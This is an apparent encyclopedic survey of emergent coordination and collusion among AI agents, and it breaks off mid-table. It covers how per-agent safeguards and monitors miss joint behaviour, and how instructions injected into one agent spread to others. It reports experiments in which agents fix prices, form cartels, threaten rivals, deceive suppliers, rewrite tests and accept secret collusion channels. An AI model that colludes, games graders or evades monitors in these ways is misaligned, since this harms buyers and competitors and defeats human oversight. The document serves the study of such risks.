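# Emergent coordination and collusion among AI agents: divided roles, shared memory and the testing of whole systems

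## How systems of several AI agents work and where their safeguards sit

Emergent coordination among AI agents is joint behaviour that arises from their interaction and that they were not instructed to produce. An agent here is a language model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools and acting on files, accounts or other systems. Two or more agents form a multi-agent system if their outputs or actions can affect one another, even if nobody planned it. Much emergent coordination is harmless, and some is useful. It becomes collusion when it serves the participating agents' aims at the expense of the people or shared goal they are meant to serve.

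Developers design most safeguards for single agents. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aligning AI Teams* that developers apply alignment training to one model at a time, teaching it to be honest and to refuse harmful requests, and then test the result with one agent and one user. How well these safeguards work in a group depends on how the agents work and what connects them.

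### From language model to agent

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when the software around it, known as the harness, runs it in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, divides this loop into planning, acting and observing. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a program. The model reads the request, reasons about where the fault may lie and writes a call to a tool, such as "run the tests". The harness runs the tests and adds the error message to the model's input. The model reads the message, edits a file, calls for the tests again and continues until the work is done or someone stops it. The harness can also include checkpoints at which a person has to approve the next action.

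At each step, everything the model takes into account, including the instructions, the conversation and the results of earlier tool calls, has to fit into its context window, the amount of text it can process at once. The model retains nothing between steps, so the harness supplies the text again each time. On a long task the text outgrows the window, and the harness has to cut or condense the older parts. Wibowo and Polyzos (2026), in *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents*, explain that this can remove the mention of a user's medical allergy, or the safety instructions, which tend to come at the beginning. Designers can pin those instructions so that they are never dropped. They can also have older exchanges summarised, but a summary may lose a subtle constraint.

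An agent needs external memory to keep information beyond its context window. It writes text to a store outside the model and reads it back later. Wibowo and Polyzos sort the contents of long-term memory into rules, facts and records of past behaviour. Commercial products now supply the storage. OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026) presents a harness that keeps agents running for days and gives them an environment where they can work with files and save intermediate results. Customers choose the tools and the environment, while OpenAI handles orchestration and condenses the context.

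A store turns into shared memory as soon as a second agent reads what the first one wrote. It can take several forms:

- a working directory or code repository, where one agent opens files that another has edited;
- a notes file or library, where an agent leaves facts or methods for whichever agent comes next;
- a message channel or board (in one incident of 2026 the agents built the board themselves);
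- a cache, which keeps the results of earlier work so that nobody has to repeat it;
- ordinary office documents and calendars that several people's agents can edit.

Unlike most messages, files and cached results often don't identify their source, so an agent that reads one may be unable to tell whether a person, a program or another agent produced it. Wibowo and Polyzos therefore advise developers to treat every memory store as a trust boundary, a point at which the system checks incoming data before relying on it.

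### Orchestrators, peers and strangers

The simplest arrangement has an orchestrator, an agent that divides a task and hands the parts to sub-agents. In an example from OpenAI's developer documentation, a main agent summarises two software updates by giving each set of release notes to a separate sub-agent, waiting for both and merging their findings. Srinivasan and colleagues used a larger version for their experiments, with one project manager and eight coders all running on the same model. The manager explores the code, splits the job into eight modules and assigns one to each coder. Every agent has its own context, so none can read another's reasoning, and the coders cannot message one another directly. But all nine share one workspace, where a coder can open anything another agent has left, so agents can influence one another in ways that a diagram of reporting lines would not show.

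In a group of peers, no agent is in charge. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company taking on a new employee. The human-resources agent processes the hire, an IT agent sets up the accounts, and a finance agent arranges the pay. Each agent belongs to a different department and needs something from the others. A system can combine the two arrangements. Srinivasan and colleagues also tested their team with a group chat that all nine agents could read and post in, so the coders could settle questions with one another while the manager still handed out the work.

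Strangers are agents with different owners and no common instructions that meet because they use the same market, calendar or code repository. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes an early, harmless case that involved no language models. In 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon kept adjusting their prices in response to each other until both were offering a biology textbook for $24 million. Neither seller had planned this, and the programs interacted through their public prices without exchanging messages.

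It is hard to say how common such systems are. Agents in general are spreading, at least in large organisations. McKinsey's annual survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that 40% of respondents from large organisations were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share at smaller ones stayed at 22%. These figures don't show whether the agents interact. *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (2026) describes orchestration as rapidly becoming the dominant architecture for enterprise AI, citing a count by the research firm Gartner in which inquiries about multi-agent systems rose by 1,445% between early 2024 and mid-2025, but inquiries measure interest rather than use. Reid and colleagues consulted insurers, banks, online marketplaces and start-ups for their 2026 report and found that multi-agent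 coordination by design was still "rare". In many systems that looked like teams, only one agent was active at a time, and it handed over the full context to the next.

Their main exception was programming, where commercial tools already start worker agents to handle parts of a job in parallel. That exception has probably grown since their report came out in August, because OpenAI's September product lets developers turn on sub-agents with a setting. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its researchers use coding agents throughout the day, often in several sessions at once. Whether those sessions amount to a multi-agent system depends on whether they touch the same files, and none of these sources gives a count of such systems.

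### What each safeguard covers

A safeguard is anything meant to prevent harmful conduct. Common safeguards differ in how much of a multi-agent system they cover.

| Safeguard | How it works | What it normally covers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | Training leads the model to decline harmful requests | One agent, and only what is in its context window |
| Input and output filters | A separate program checks text on its way into or out of a model | One message, or a short stretch of conversation |
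| Permission limits | The system restricts which tools, files and accounts an agent can use | One agent |
| Isolation | The agent runs in a closed environment, or sandbox, with little or no access to the outside | One agent, or a group that shares a sandbox |
| Monitor | A program or model reads a record of what an agent does and raises an alarm | One agent, unless someone supplies the records of all of them together |
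| Grader | A program or model scores the work | The output of one agent or of the team, seldom the route to it |

Most of these safeguards apply to a single agent or to something smaller. Isolation can enclose a whole group, but it does not regulate what happens inside the group, and it is weakened by any store that agents both inside and outside can write to. A monitor could in principle cover everything, but someone would first have to collect all the records, align them in time and decide what a suspicious pattern across them would look like.

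Safeguards that check agents one at a time can miss what the agents do together. Suppose a company allows each of its ten purchasing agents to spend up to £1,000 without human approval. All ten order the same item, each placing a £900 order, and the company spends £9,000 that no person approved. Each request is ordinary, so the agents' refusal training does not apply. A filter that examines each order finds nothing wrong, every agent stays within its permissions, and a monitor reading any one record sees a routine purchase. Only a check on the total would catch the problem. The agents may have reacted separately to the same low-stock warning, which would be an accident, or they may have split one large order to stay under the limit, which would be collusion. The checks on individual agents return the same result in both cases.

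Reid and colleagues argue in their 2026 report that failures of this sort cannot be broken down into failures of individual agents, so whoever governs the system has to govern it as a whole. Such failures can also happen when the agents have no limit to get around. For one task, Srinivasan and colleagues had their team of agents write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Each coder might check that its own module meets its specification but never run the assembled program on patient data, so none of them would find out that the program sends sick people home.

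Adding another model as a checker helps only if the checker stays independent. Hammond and colleagues note that many promising approaches to building safe AI depend on AI systems not cooperating with each other, as when one model oversees another. If the overseer learns to cooperate with the model it is supposed to watch, it is no longer an independent check.

An agent working towards a grader's score may raise it in a way the task's designers did not intend, which is called reward hacking. For example, a coding agent scored on passing tests can rewrite the tests instead of repairing the program. Dario Amodei and colleagues included the problem in their 2016 paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". A single agent can do this alone, but in a group one agent can come up with the shortcut and another can carry it out, and a grader that checks only the finished work will reward both.

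Many companies use automated scores as the last check before a change goes live, or plan to. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on a VentureBeat survey from August. Among respondents whose organisations run autonomous agents, 56% said they already let some changes to live systems through on automated evaluation alone, or were building towards that within a year. The figure was 75% in July, though such a large drop in one month may partly reflect who answered.

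### Where the concern comes from

The worry that machines might cooperate against people's interests developed around pricing, before there were agents built on language models. The legal scholars Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke were among those who warned in the 2010s that pricing software could collude. Economists including Emilio Calvano and Stephanie Assad then reported evidence, from simulations and from German petrol stations, that algorithms can sometimes learn to collude without being instructed to.

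In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues published a technical report for the Cooperative AI Foundation on how systems of advanced AI agents can fail. They sort the failures by whether people want the agents to cooperate and whether the agents' objectives are identical, mixed or opposed.

Miscoordination occurs when agents share an objective but fail to match their actions. The report's example used two copies of GPT-3.5, one trained on American driving rules, under which cars pull to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other on Indian conventions, under which they pull to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, although each copy would have managed among drivers trained the same way. Copies without the special training failed in two.

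In the report, conflict broadly means any case where agents with partly different objectives reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for the others. Hammond and colleagues cite GovSim, a test in which language models share a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. The best of the 15 models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of runs.

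Collusion is cooperation where people do not want it. Markets are the standard case, since buyers benefit when sellers compete. Economists usually define collusion in a way that assumes each party has a selfish reason to compete and overcomes it. The report's definition also covers agents whose interests coincide from the start and whose joint aim conflicts with what people want from them. The remaining combination, opposed objectives where cooperation is desirable, is empty because agents have no joint benefit to miss if one can gain only what another loses.

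The driving and fishing tests used models that are now old, and current ones might do much better. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as models get better at communicating and at predicting one another. They do not extend this expectation to conflict and collusion. Those problems come from a tension between the agents' objectives and the outcome people want, and more capable agents may make them worse.

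## What counts as collusion, and how it is measured

Ten purchasing agents that together overspend may have colluded, or they may have reacted separately to the same low-stock warning. Telling these cases apart requires a definition of collusion, and there is no standard one. Hammond and colleagues say the word generally refers to secretive cooperation between some parties at the expense of others. It is unclear how much of this definition applies to language models, which may not be hiding anything or intending to cheat anyone.

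### Coordination, collusion and emergence

Agents coordinate when they adjust their actions to one another. A coding agent might see another agent working on the login page and take the payment page instead, which is presumably what its owner wants. Coordination is unsanctioned if the agents were meant to work independently, or if they use a channel that nobody approved. For example, an examiner might ask two agents to mark the same essays separately, and one might find the other's marks in a shared folder before deciding on its own. The marks may all be fair, but the examiner no longer has two independent opinions.

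Collusion advances the agents' aims at others' expense. An aim here is whatever the agents' behaviour works towards, such as a high score, and the word implies nothing about inner wishes. Collusion doesn't have to be unsanctioned in the sense above, since agents can collude in a group chat their developers set up.

Reid and colleagues describe explicit collusion as agents openly discussing their strategy with one another. Tacit collusion involves no messages, only publicly visible actions. Each seller sees the others' prices and concludes on its own that undercutting them would be unprofitable. Hammond and colleagues warn that this distinction may not hold for agents that communicate in very different ways from people. For example, an auction bid is an action, but its exact amount could also be a signal.

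Collusion is not emergent if a researcher told the agents to form a secret alliance, even if their methods are inventive. Behaviour is also not emergent if each agent would have done the same thing alone. To check this, researchers need a solo baseline, which is the result of one agent, or of agents that cannot interact, on the same task with the same resources.

### Copies, conformity and infection

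Two copies of one model often make the same choice because they are the same model. Hammond and colleagues point out that decisions can become correlated only through some transfer of information, which can come from a common cause as well as from communication. For copies, the common cause is their shared training. If they still choose alike when neither can see the other's messages or actions, their interaction did not produce the match.

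An agent that knows it is facing a copy of itself may reason that the copy will choose as it does, and that both will do better if they cooperate. Douglas Hofstadter called this superrationality in 1983. Two pricing agents that reasoned this way could keep prices high without seeing each other's prices. Separating them would not end the behaviour, because each would still be responding to the other, or at least to a prediction of it. A tester would also have to vary what the agents believe about their opponents.

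Conformity is harder to separate from collusion because the agents influence one another. In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had adversarial agents spread false claims among a group that was scheduling meetings, such as that one participant would be away all week. A slide presentation by Nakamura and colleagues reports that in most network layouts, belief in such a claim rose roughly in proportion to the number of agents repeating it. Belief often stayed low where agents had short paths to one another and could cross-check. The agents spreading the claim are colluding, while an agent that accepts it and plans around it is conforming, because it has been deceived and gains nothing by going along.

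Infection starts when an attacker gives one agent malicious instructions, which then spread to other agents. Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, observed this in a simulated team. Without defences, the attacker got the intended outcome in about 23% of runs, averaged over five OpenAI models that are now old. The best defence cut this to 10%, though for some models the safest agents were also more likely to refuse unusual but harmless requests.

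A team of agents infected by an attacker's instructions pursues the attacker's aim, and most of the agents may believe they are obeying a legitimate order. From outside, the team can look like a conspiracy because some agents follow the instructions and also press others to comply. The behaviour should stop without the attacker's text, whereas colluding agents need no attacker to start. Checking where an instruction came from helps against infection, but it does little about agents that share an aim and send one another authentic messages.

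### Whether collusion requires intent

*Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems* (Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues, 2023) gives a general formal definition of collusion between learning agents. According to *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026), that definition started from the usual components of collusion: a secret agreement, an intention to work together, and mutual benefit at the expense of others. Foxabbott and colleagues dropped the secret agreement because the harm is the same whether or not the agents hide it, and dropped the intention because they did not want to assume that artificial systems have intentions.

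A change in the agents' joint behaviour is weakly collusive if it raises every colluder's payoff and lowers every victim's. It is strongly collusive if the old and new behaviours are also both Nash equilibria, meaning that no agent could gain by changing its own behaviour alone.

Rose and colleagues object that defining collusion by payoffs still depends on intention. To say that a colluder is better off, one has to know what it values, and language models may not have consistent values. Their example is the 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The harm that mattered was to Hugging Face, but the attack left no agent worse off and none obviously better off, except when judged by the goal OpenAI had set.

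They therefore let an outside party, such as the operator of the platform, decide which actions are harmful. On their definition, a group colludes if three conditions hold:

- its members have communicated, whether directly, through intermediaries or by observing one another's past actions;
- each member takes the harmful action;
- the communication caused it, so that without the communication the agent would not have acted that way.

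In practice, Rose and colleagues drop the last condition, because testing it means rerunning events with a message removed, which an investigator can't always do. The drawback is that the weaker definition, in its mathematical form, would also cover two copies that exchanged a few irrelevant messages and then independently made the same harmful mistake.

Competition law has faced a similar problem with people. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that nobody can verify whether executives coordinate through strategic reasoning or habit, and that enforcement targets "conduct, not cognition". But parallel pricing is generally legal without proof of agreement or intent, as *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) notes. It argues that the law tolerates parallel pricing because it assumes tacit collusion is difficult and unstable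 for firms acting independently, and that this assumption fails for AI agents.

A definition of collusion between agents doesn't have to include intent, but intent still affects what happens after someone intervenes. Agents that fell into a harmful pattern by responding to each other's moves may stop once they can no longer see those moves, whereas agents pursuing a joint aim may look for another channel.

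### An agreement or a harmful outcome

Some people hold that collusion requires an agreement or shared plan, usually a secret one. Others think an unwanted joint outcome is enough. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) takes the broader view and counts it as collusion whenever autonomous agents "cooperate in an undesired manner". *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) combines the two views. It requires secret collaboration against the designer's rules, but the collaboration can be tacit and without explicit malicious intent.

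The agreement view has difficulty with sellers that match prices without exchanging messages. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) defines tacit collusion as an ability to coordinate "even in the absence of explicit agreement", and adds that it could arise without the firms' intention or awareness. Anyone who requires an agreement has to exclude such cases or broaden "agreement" to include a mutual expectation. The outcome view counts them as collusion because buyers pay more. But buyers also pay more when every seller's costs rise, which isn't collusion, so the outcome view must also require that each seller keeps its price high because of how the others behave or are likely to respond.

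Suppose several agents take a test separately but post their answers where the others can read them. They have a plan of sorts, even if each agent posts only because others do, but it may not be secret. A post on the forum LessWrong, *collusion is just cooperation that you don't like*, started a debate about this after OpenAI's agents had worked together over their own message board. One reader replied that collusion means a secret agreement. The other side cited an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, which found only rare and weak signs that the agents were trying to evade detection by humans, though people still called their behaviour collusion. Those who defined collusion as secret agreement pointed to the agents' attempts to alter records of their activity, but the investigators had concluded that these were meant to fool an automated scorer.

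Secrecy isn't sufficient for collusion either. In the discussion's example, friends planning a surprise party keep a secret but aren't colluding. Whether the agents taking the test collude by posting answers depends on what the scores are for. If the scores are supposed to show what each agent can do alone, posting answers is collusion, because it raises the scores and makes them useless to the people who wanted to know that. Agents solving one problem as a team should post their answers.

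Copies of a model that fail in the same way are a problem for the outcome view. Suppose two copies review the same program and both miss the same fault. The outcome is harmful, and they produced it jointly in the sense that either could have prevented it by catching the fault, but neither responded to the other. Calling this collusion would send an investigator looking for a hidden communication channel, when the useful step is to replace one of the reviewers with a different model.

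The definition used here therefore requires agents to respond to one another and to advance their aims while harming the people or goal they should be serving. It doesn't require secrecy or a stated agreement. It does have to specify whose loss counts. In the LessWrong post's example, a monitor reports a misbehaving agent to human reviewers, who shut it down. If only payoffs mattered, this would count as collusion by the monitor and the reviewers against the agent.

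That post concludes, more pessimistically, that collusion has no neutral definition and is just cooperation people dislike. Collusion uses the same skills that developers train into agents for large coding projects, so it may be hard to get the wanted cooperation without the collusion. This is a good argument against expecting training to remove the ability to collude, but it does not rule out measuring collusion in a task where everyone has agreed in advance on what the agents should achieve.

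### Measuring collusion with regret

Nakamura and colleagues built Colosseum, a framework for auditing collusion, around tasks of that kind. They model each task as a distributed constraint optimisation problem. Every agent controls some of the choices, such as which time slot to accept for a meeting, and a set of scoring functions rates combinations of choices. One function might give points if two participants pick the same slot. The joint objective is the sum of these functions:

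F(x) = f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_K(x)

Here x is the full list of everyone's choices, and x* is the list with the highest total. A coalition S of at least two agents is Δ-collusive if its choices cost the group at least Δ points:

F(x*) − F(x_S, x_rest) ≥ Δ

Here x_S stands for the coalition's choices and x_rest for those of the agents outside it. The difference on the left is the overall regret. If the true optimum cannot be computed, the result of a normal run without collusion replaces it.

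A coalition may care about the official objective and also about a hidden one, F_c. Nakamura and colleagues represent this with a weight λ between 0 and 1:

F_λ(x) = (1 − λ)F(x) + λF_c(x)

At λ = 0 the agents are loyal, and at λ = 1 they pursue only the hidden objective. The value of λ describes how strongly the agents behave as if they had a second goal, though no such number exists inside a language model.

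To see who gains, the framework also calculates each agent's regret, which is the most the agent could have earned by changing only its own choice, minus what it did earn. The coalition's advantage is the average regret of the agents outside it minus the average regret of its members. A positive figure means that outsiders, on average, fell further short of what they could have earned than members did.

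In this example, three agents, A, B and C, each claim one of four tasks. The table shows what each task is worth to each agent. If two agents claim the same task, it is worth nothing to either.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| B | 8 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 5 | 7 | 5 | 2 |

The best allocation gives task 1 to A, task 2 to B and task 3 to C, for a total of 10 + 6 + 5 = 21. But B and C would together earn 8 + 7 = 15 instead of 11 if they took tasks 1 and 2. If their hidden objective is their own combined reward, they prefer this when λ is above one third. A is left with task 3, and the total falls to 19. If B and C also tell A that task 3 is gone, A takes task 4, and the total falls to 16.

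| What happens | Joint reward | Overall regret | Coalition's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three cooperate | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| B and C take tasks 1 and 2 | 19 | 2 | 0 |
| They also mislead A about task 3 | 16 | 5 | 3 |

In the last row, A earned 1 but could have earned 4 by claiming task 3, so its regret is 3. B and C could not have improved on their choices, so their regret is 0. The middle row shows a weakness of the measure. A earned 6 points less than it would have under the best allocation, but it could not have earned more once tasks 1 and 2 were taken, so its regret is 0 and the coalition appears to have no advantage. Only the overall regret shows the loss, which is a reason to report both figures.

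### What a private channel changed

Regret alone cannot establish collusion, because honest agents also make poor choices. Nakamura and colleagues therefore compared matched runs. In their main test, modelled on the ticketing software Jira, six agents divide up programming tasks. Each has private information about its skills and available hours. The agents first discuss who should do what, and then each claims one task or none. The score rises for finished and urgent tasks and falls for poor matches and duplicate claims.

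In one condition, all six agents talk only in public. In another, two agents chosen at random also share a private channel. The instructions are otherwise the same in both conditions, and nothing in them hints at collusion. The researchers call any resulting difference "unprompted collusion". This is close to what "emergent" means here, although the researchers created the opportunity. In a third condition, they tell the two agents that they are in a secret coalition and should maximise their joint reward.

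They ran the first two conditions on 19 models, with the same ten starting set-ups for each. Another language model scored the messages for collusion from 0 to 5. Adding the private channel raised that score by 0.51 on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.35 to 0.71. The coalition's advantage rose by 0.31 points, but the interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so the channel may have had no effect on it.

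Even the increase in talk may not be evidence of collusion. On one of the scales, a score of 2 means mild coordination that could be normal cooperation, and two agents with a private channel have an innocent reason to use it to sort out their tasks. On 36 transcripts, the judge agreed with the consensus of human raters about as well as a single rater did. But some messages were hard to explain as normal cooperation. Two agents running on Kimi K2 Instruct, without any prompt to collude, planned to claim a task in public so that another agent would give it up.

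The private channel did affect actions in one model, GPT-4.1 mini. Nakamura and colleagues ran it on 50 set-ups, and the channel raised the coalition's advantage by 2.18 points (interval 0.07 to 4.30). They had picked this model because its earlier result was high, and they call the finding exploratory. Larger models tended to show less of this effect than smaller ones, so the result may not apply to the strongest current systems.

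### Collusion on paper

Nakamura and colleagues use "attempted collusion", or "collusion on paper", for cases where agents plan to collude but don't act on the plan. In direct collusion, the agents' messages and actions agree, while in hidden collusion the messages look harmless but the coalition gains. In the first comparison of six models, they classed Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o mini as direct, two versions of Kimi K2 as attempted, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini as hidden. These labels are tentative because there were so few runs per model.

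Nakamura and colleagues tested whether the Kimi agents had failed only because others had already claimed the good tasks. When the coalition chose first, it did little better, because the agents did not take the better tasks open to them. The researchers conclude that the agents were unable to coordinate their collusion. Another possible explanation is that the private channel prompted conspiratorial language that had little connection with how the agents chose tasks.

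An auditor who read only the messages would therefore accuse the Kimi agents, which did little damage, and clear GPT-4.1 mini. Across the 19 models, the rise in the judge's score did not predict the rise in the coalition's advantage (the correlation was −0.24, too weak to distinguish from zero). A failed plan is still worth knowing about, since a more capable model might carry it out.

Judging by actions alone can mislead in a different way, because two agents with a private channel may do better than the rest by cheating or simply by having more information. The size of the damage also depends on what the agents control. In Colosseum's hospital task, where the researchers instructed agents to pursue harmful goals, coalitions that included the agent in charge of supplies reliably succeeded, while coalitions of hospital departments alone often failed. A low regret score can therefore reflect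 either a lack of power or good behaviour.

Reading the private messages did help when agents both discussed their plans and acted on them. Nakamura and colleagues told pairs of GPT-5.4 mini agents to collude and had a monitor post any suspicious private messages on the public board. The coalition's advantage fell from 3.80 to 0.42 points across 40 paired runs. This kind of monitor doesn't work against tacit collusion, because the agents send no suspicious messages for it to post.

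## Collusion without instruction in markets and games

Tacit collusion depends on each seller working out how its rivals would respond to a price cut. Economists' standard model of this reasoning shows when a high price can last, which provides a benchmark for experiments with AI agents as sellers.

### When a high price can last

The model is the Bertrand game, in which several sellers offer the same product and set their prices at the same moment. Customers buy from whoever is cheapest, and sellers with equal prices share the sales. Suppose each unit costs the seller $10, and 24 customers will each buy one if the price is no higher than $16. If the sellers set prices only once, a shared price of $16 isn't stable, because any of them would earn more by charging $15.99 and taking all 24 customers. The same reasoning applies to $15.99 and each lower price, down to about $10.

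When sellers compete over repeated rounds, one that undercuts the others risks losing future profit. Suppose each seller charges $16 as long as the others do, but sells at cost forever once anyone undercuts. At $16, they earn a total profit of Π = 24 × $6 = $144 a round, so each of n sellers gets Π/n. A seller that undercuts by a cent gets almost all of Π for one round and nothing after that.

Whether undercutting pays depends on how much the seller values later profits. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is what a dollar in the next round is worth to it now. A seller that keeps to the high price can expect

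Π/n + δΠ/n + δ²Π/n + … = Π / (n(1 − δ))

The high price lasts if this is at least Π, the gain from undercutting. Dividing both sides by Π and rearranging gives

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

With three sellers, the discount factor δ must be at least 0.67, because each earns $48 a round and undercutting brings in three rounds' profit at once. With eight sellers, each earns $18, undercutting brings in eight rounds' profit, and the threshold rises to 0.875. δ can also stand for the chance that the game continues after each round. The expected number of rounds, counting the current one, is then 1/(1 − δ), so the sellers must expect at least n rounds to meet the condition.

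The threshold also depends on how quickly rivals notice cheating. If they take two rounds to react, the cheat collects Π twice and the condition becomes δ² ≥ 1 − 1/n, so δ must be at least about 0.82 with three sellers and 0.94 with eight. A public price list therefore makes collusion easier, because rivals notice a price cut sooner. The threshold doesn't depend on the agreed price. It is the same for $12 as for $16, and selling at cost is stable whatever δ is. The model can therefore be used to work out which prices can last, but not which one the sellers will choose. Being able to talk to one another helps them choose.

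In theory, collusion breaks down when the last round is known. If everyone knows that round 50 is the last, nobody has future profits to protect in it, so everyone undercuts. Nothing that happens in round 49 can then affect round 50, so everyone undercuts in round 49 too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This argument assumes that sellers can cut their prices by arbitrarily small amounts, and that they all reason this way and expect the others to. If agents collude in a game with a known end, this kind of calculation can't explain it.

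### Price floors with and without a channel

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment with the Bertrand game. The researchers gave between three and eight agents identical costs and had each one maximise its own profit. When the agents also had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. One wrote in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by round 3 they had agreed on explicit price floors. When the researchers then removed every direct channel and left only a public board listing the prices, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny.

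The price floors are clear evidence of collusion, since the agents wrote down what they were doing. The matching prices are harder to interpret, because competing sellers with equal costs would also charge the same price in this game, equal to their cost. The evidence for collusion therefore depends on how far above cost the agents' prices stayed, and Anthropic does not report the price levels. Nor does it report how many rounds the agents expected to play, so readers can't compare the result with the threshold. The agents were also all Claude models, so some of the matching may come from their shared training. But similarity doesn't always help a cartel. In another of Anthropic's experiments, a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents all defected at the same time.

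Other companies' models also collude. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, a post on LessWrong, reports a series of eight-round simulated auctions in which agents running on models from all the major developers could use an optional chat channel. Without being told to collude, every model tested used the channel to agree on price floors and then enforced them.

The agents in both experiments were told to maximise profit. The prompts in *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* also made cumulative profit each agent's only goal and described its role as a pure execution algorithm, which leaves little room for concern about buyers. These results are weak evidence about agents with other goals. But the instruction is realistic for selling agents, because a shop that hands its pricing to an agent will probably ask for profit and may not think to mention competition law.

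### The vending-machine cartels

Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI models behave when they run businesses, has a richer simulation called Vending-Bench. A model starts with $500 and a vending machine and has one simulated year to make money. It has to find suppliers, negotiate with them and handle refunds. In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email one another.

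Online notes titled *Andon Labs* quote the Arena prompt used for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. The prompt told the agents that they were competing and that the less profitable ones would be shut down after a year. Cartels formed even though the agents knew when the game would end and each gained from its rivals' losses, which should make a cartel hard to sustain. In February 2026, Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. Perhaps the end was too far off to matter, or perhaps the agents were imitating human businesses rather than reasoning backwards from the last day.

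Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 explains that the company trained the previous version, Opus 4.7, in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents. Anthropic found that this training had inadvertently contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, and removed it for Opus 4.8. The explanation does not mention cartels.

According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often than recent Claude models. Unlike them, it did not lie about refunds or use its control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. In one run, the agent considered whether anyone might report it for collusion, reasoned that the simulation's rules did not forbid coordinating prices, accepted a price-fixing deal and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. It also threatened price wars against agents that strayed from the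 agreed price.

The improvement cannot all be attributed to removing the training, because Opus 4.8 had also become a worse trader. On the single-player test at the highest effort setting, its final balance was $2,992, compared with $10,937 for Opus 4.7. It fell for scams and accepted supplier prices about twice as high. A model that negotiates this badly may form fewer cartels because it is less able to organise them.

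Andon Labs also looked at why Opus 4.8 sometimes declined to collude. It seemed to be avoiding the consequences, and in one case skipped a deal because it was "probably against the rules". An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had given ethical reasons for refusing. An agent that refuses only because it expects punishment may collude once it sees that nobody is enforcing the rules. Opus 4.8 was also often aware that it was in a simulation, so it may have treated price-fixing as part of a game that could hurt no one.

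The next release, Claude Fable 5, reversed the improvement. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* found that it was the only model to start price collusion in an Arena contest with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs. NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* reports 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, two equally collusive models would show a gap at least this large about one time in ten.

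Agreements in the Arena often broke down, much as the Bertrand model predicts. The Ukrainian news report *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Sizov, 2026) describes a July contest between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. All three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, and once the others had agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. It gave up one cent of a 65-cent margin, and Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus matched the new price, Sol complained to the simulated management, which never intervened in anything, and asked it to punish Opus.

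Sol's proposal was thus partly a trick on the other sellers, and it is unclear how much it cost buyers. Broken deals were common in that contest. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs, against two for GPT and one for Kimi. Buyers pay more only while sellers keep to an agreement, so counting agreements overstates the harm to buyers. Opus 5 also proposed price floors and a division of products after recognising that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US competition law.

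In September, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported no collusion among the three models in four Arena games, although all three deceived their suppliers. Four games are too few to show that newer models have stopped colluding. Collusive behaviour changed from one release to the next over the year, so results for one model don't reliably predict how its successor will behave.

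### Accepting a secret tool

Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, let agents choose whether to collude, whereas the researchers in the private-channel experiments simply provided the channel. They offered an agent in a four-player game one of two tools, either a secret channel to one other player or a secret strategic hint that both partners would see. If the agent accepted, it picked a partner, and the tool became active only if the partner also accepted. Agents faced no penalty for refusing.

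The standard offer described the tool as secret and unfair to the other players. Ten of the twelve models still accepted both tools at least 98% of the time, while the other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused every offer. Zeng and Rudzicz then tried five other versions, which either used neutral wording, no longer presented the tool as coming from the game's designer, dropped the word "unfair", raised ethical concerns about using the tool, or warned of penalties such as losing points. The table gives acceptance rates for some of the models under three of the six wordings, with the secret channel first and the hint second.

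| Model | Standard offer (secret and unfair) | Neutral wording | Ethical concerns raised |
|---|---|---|---|
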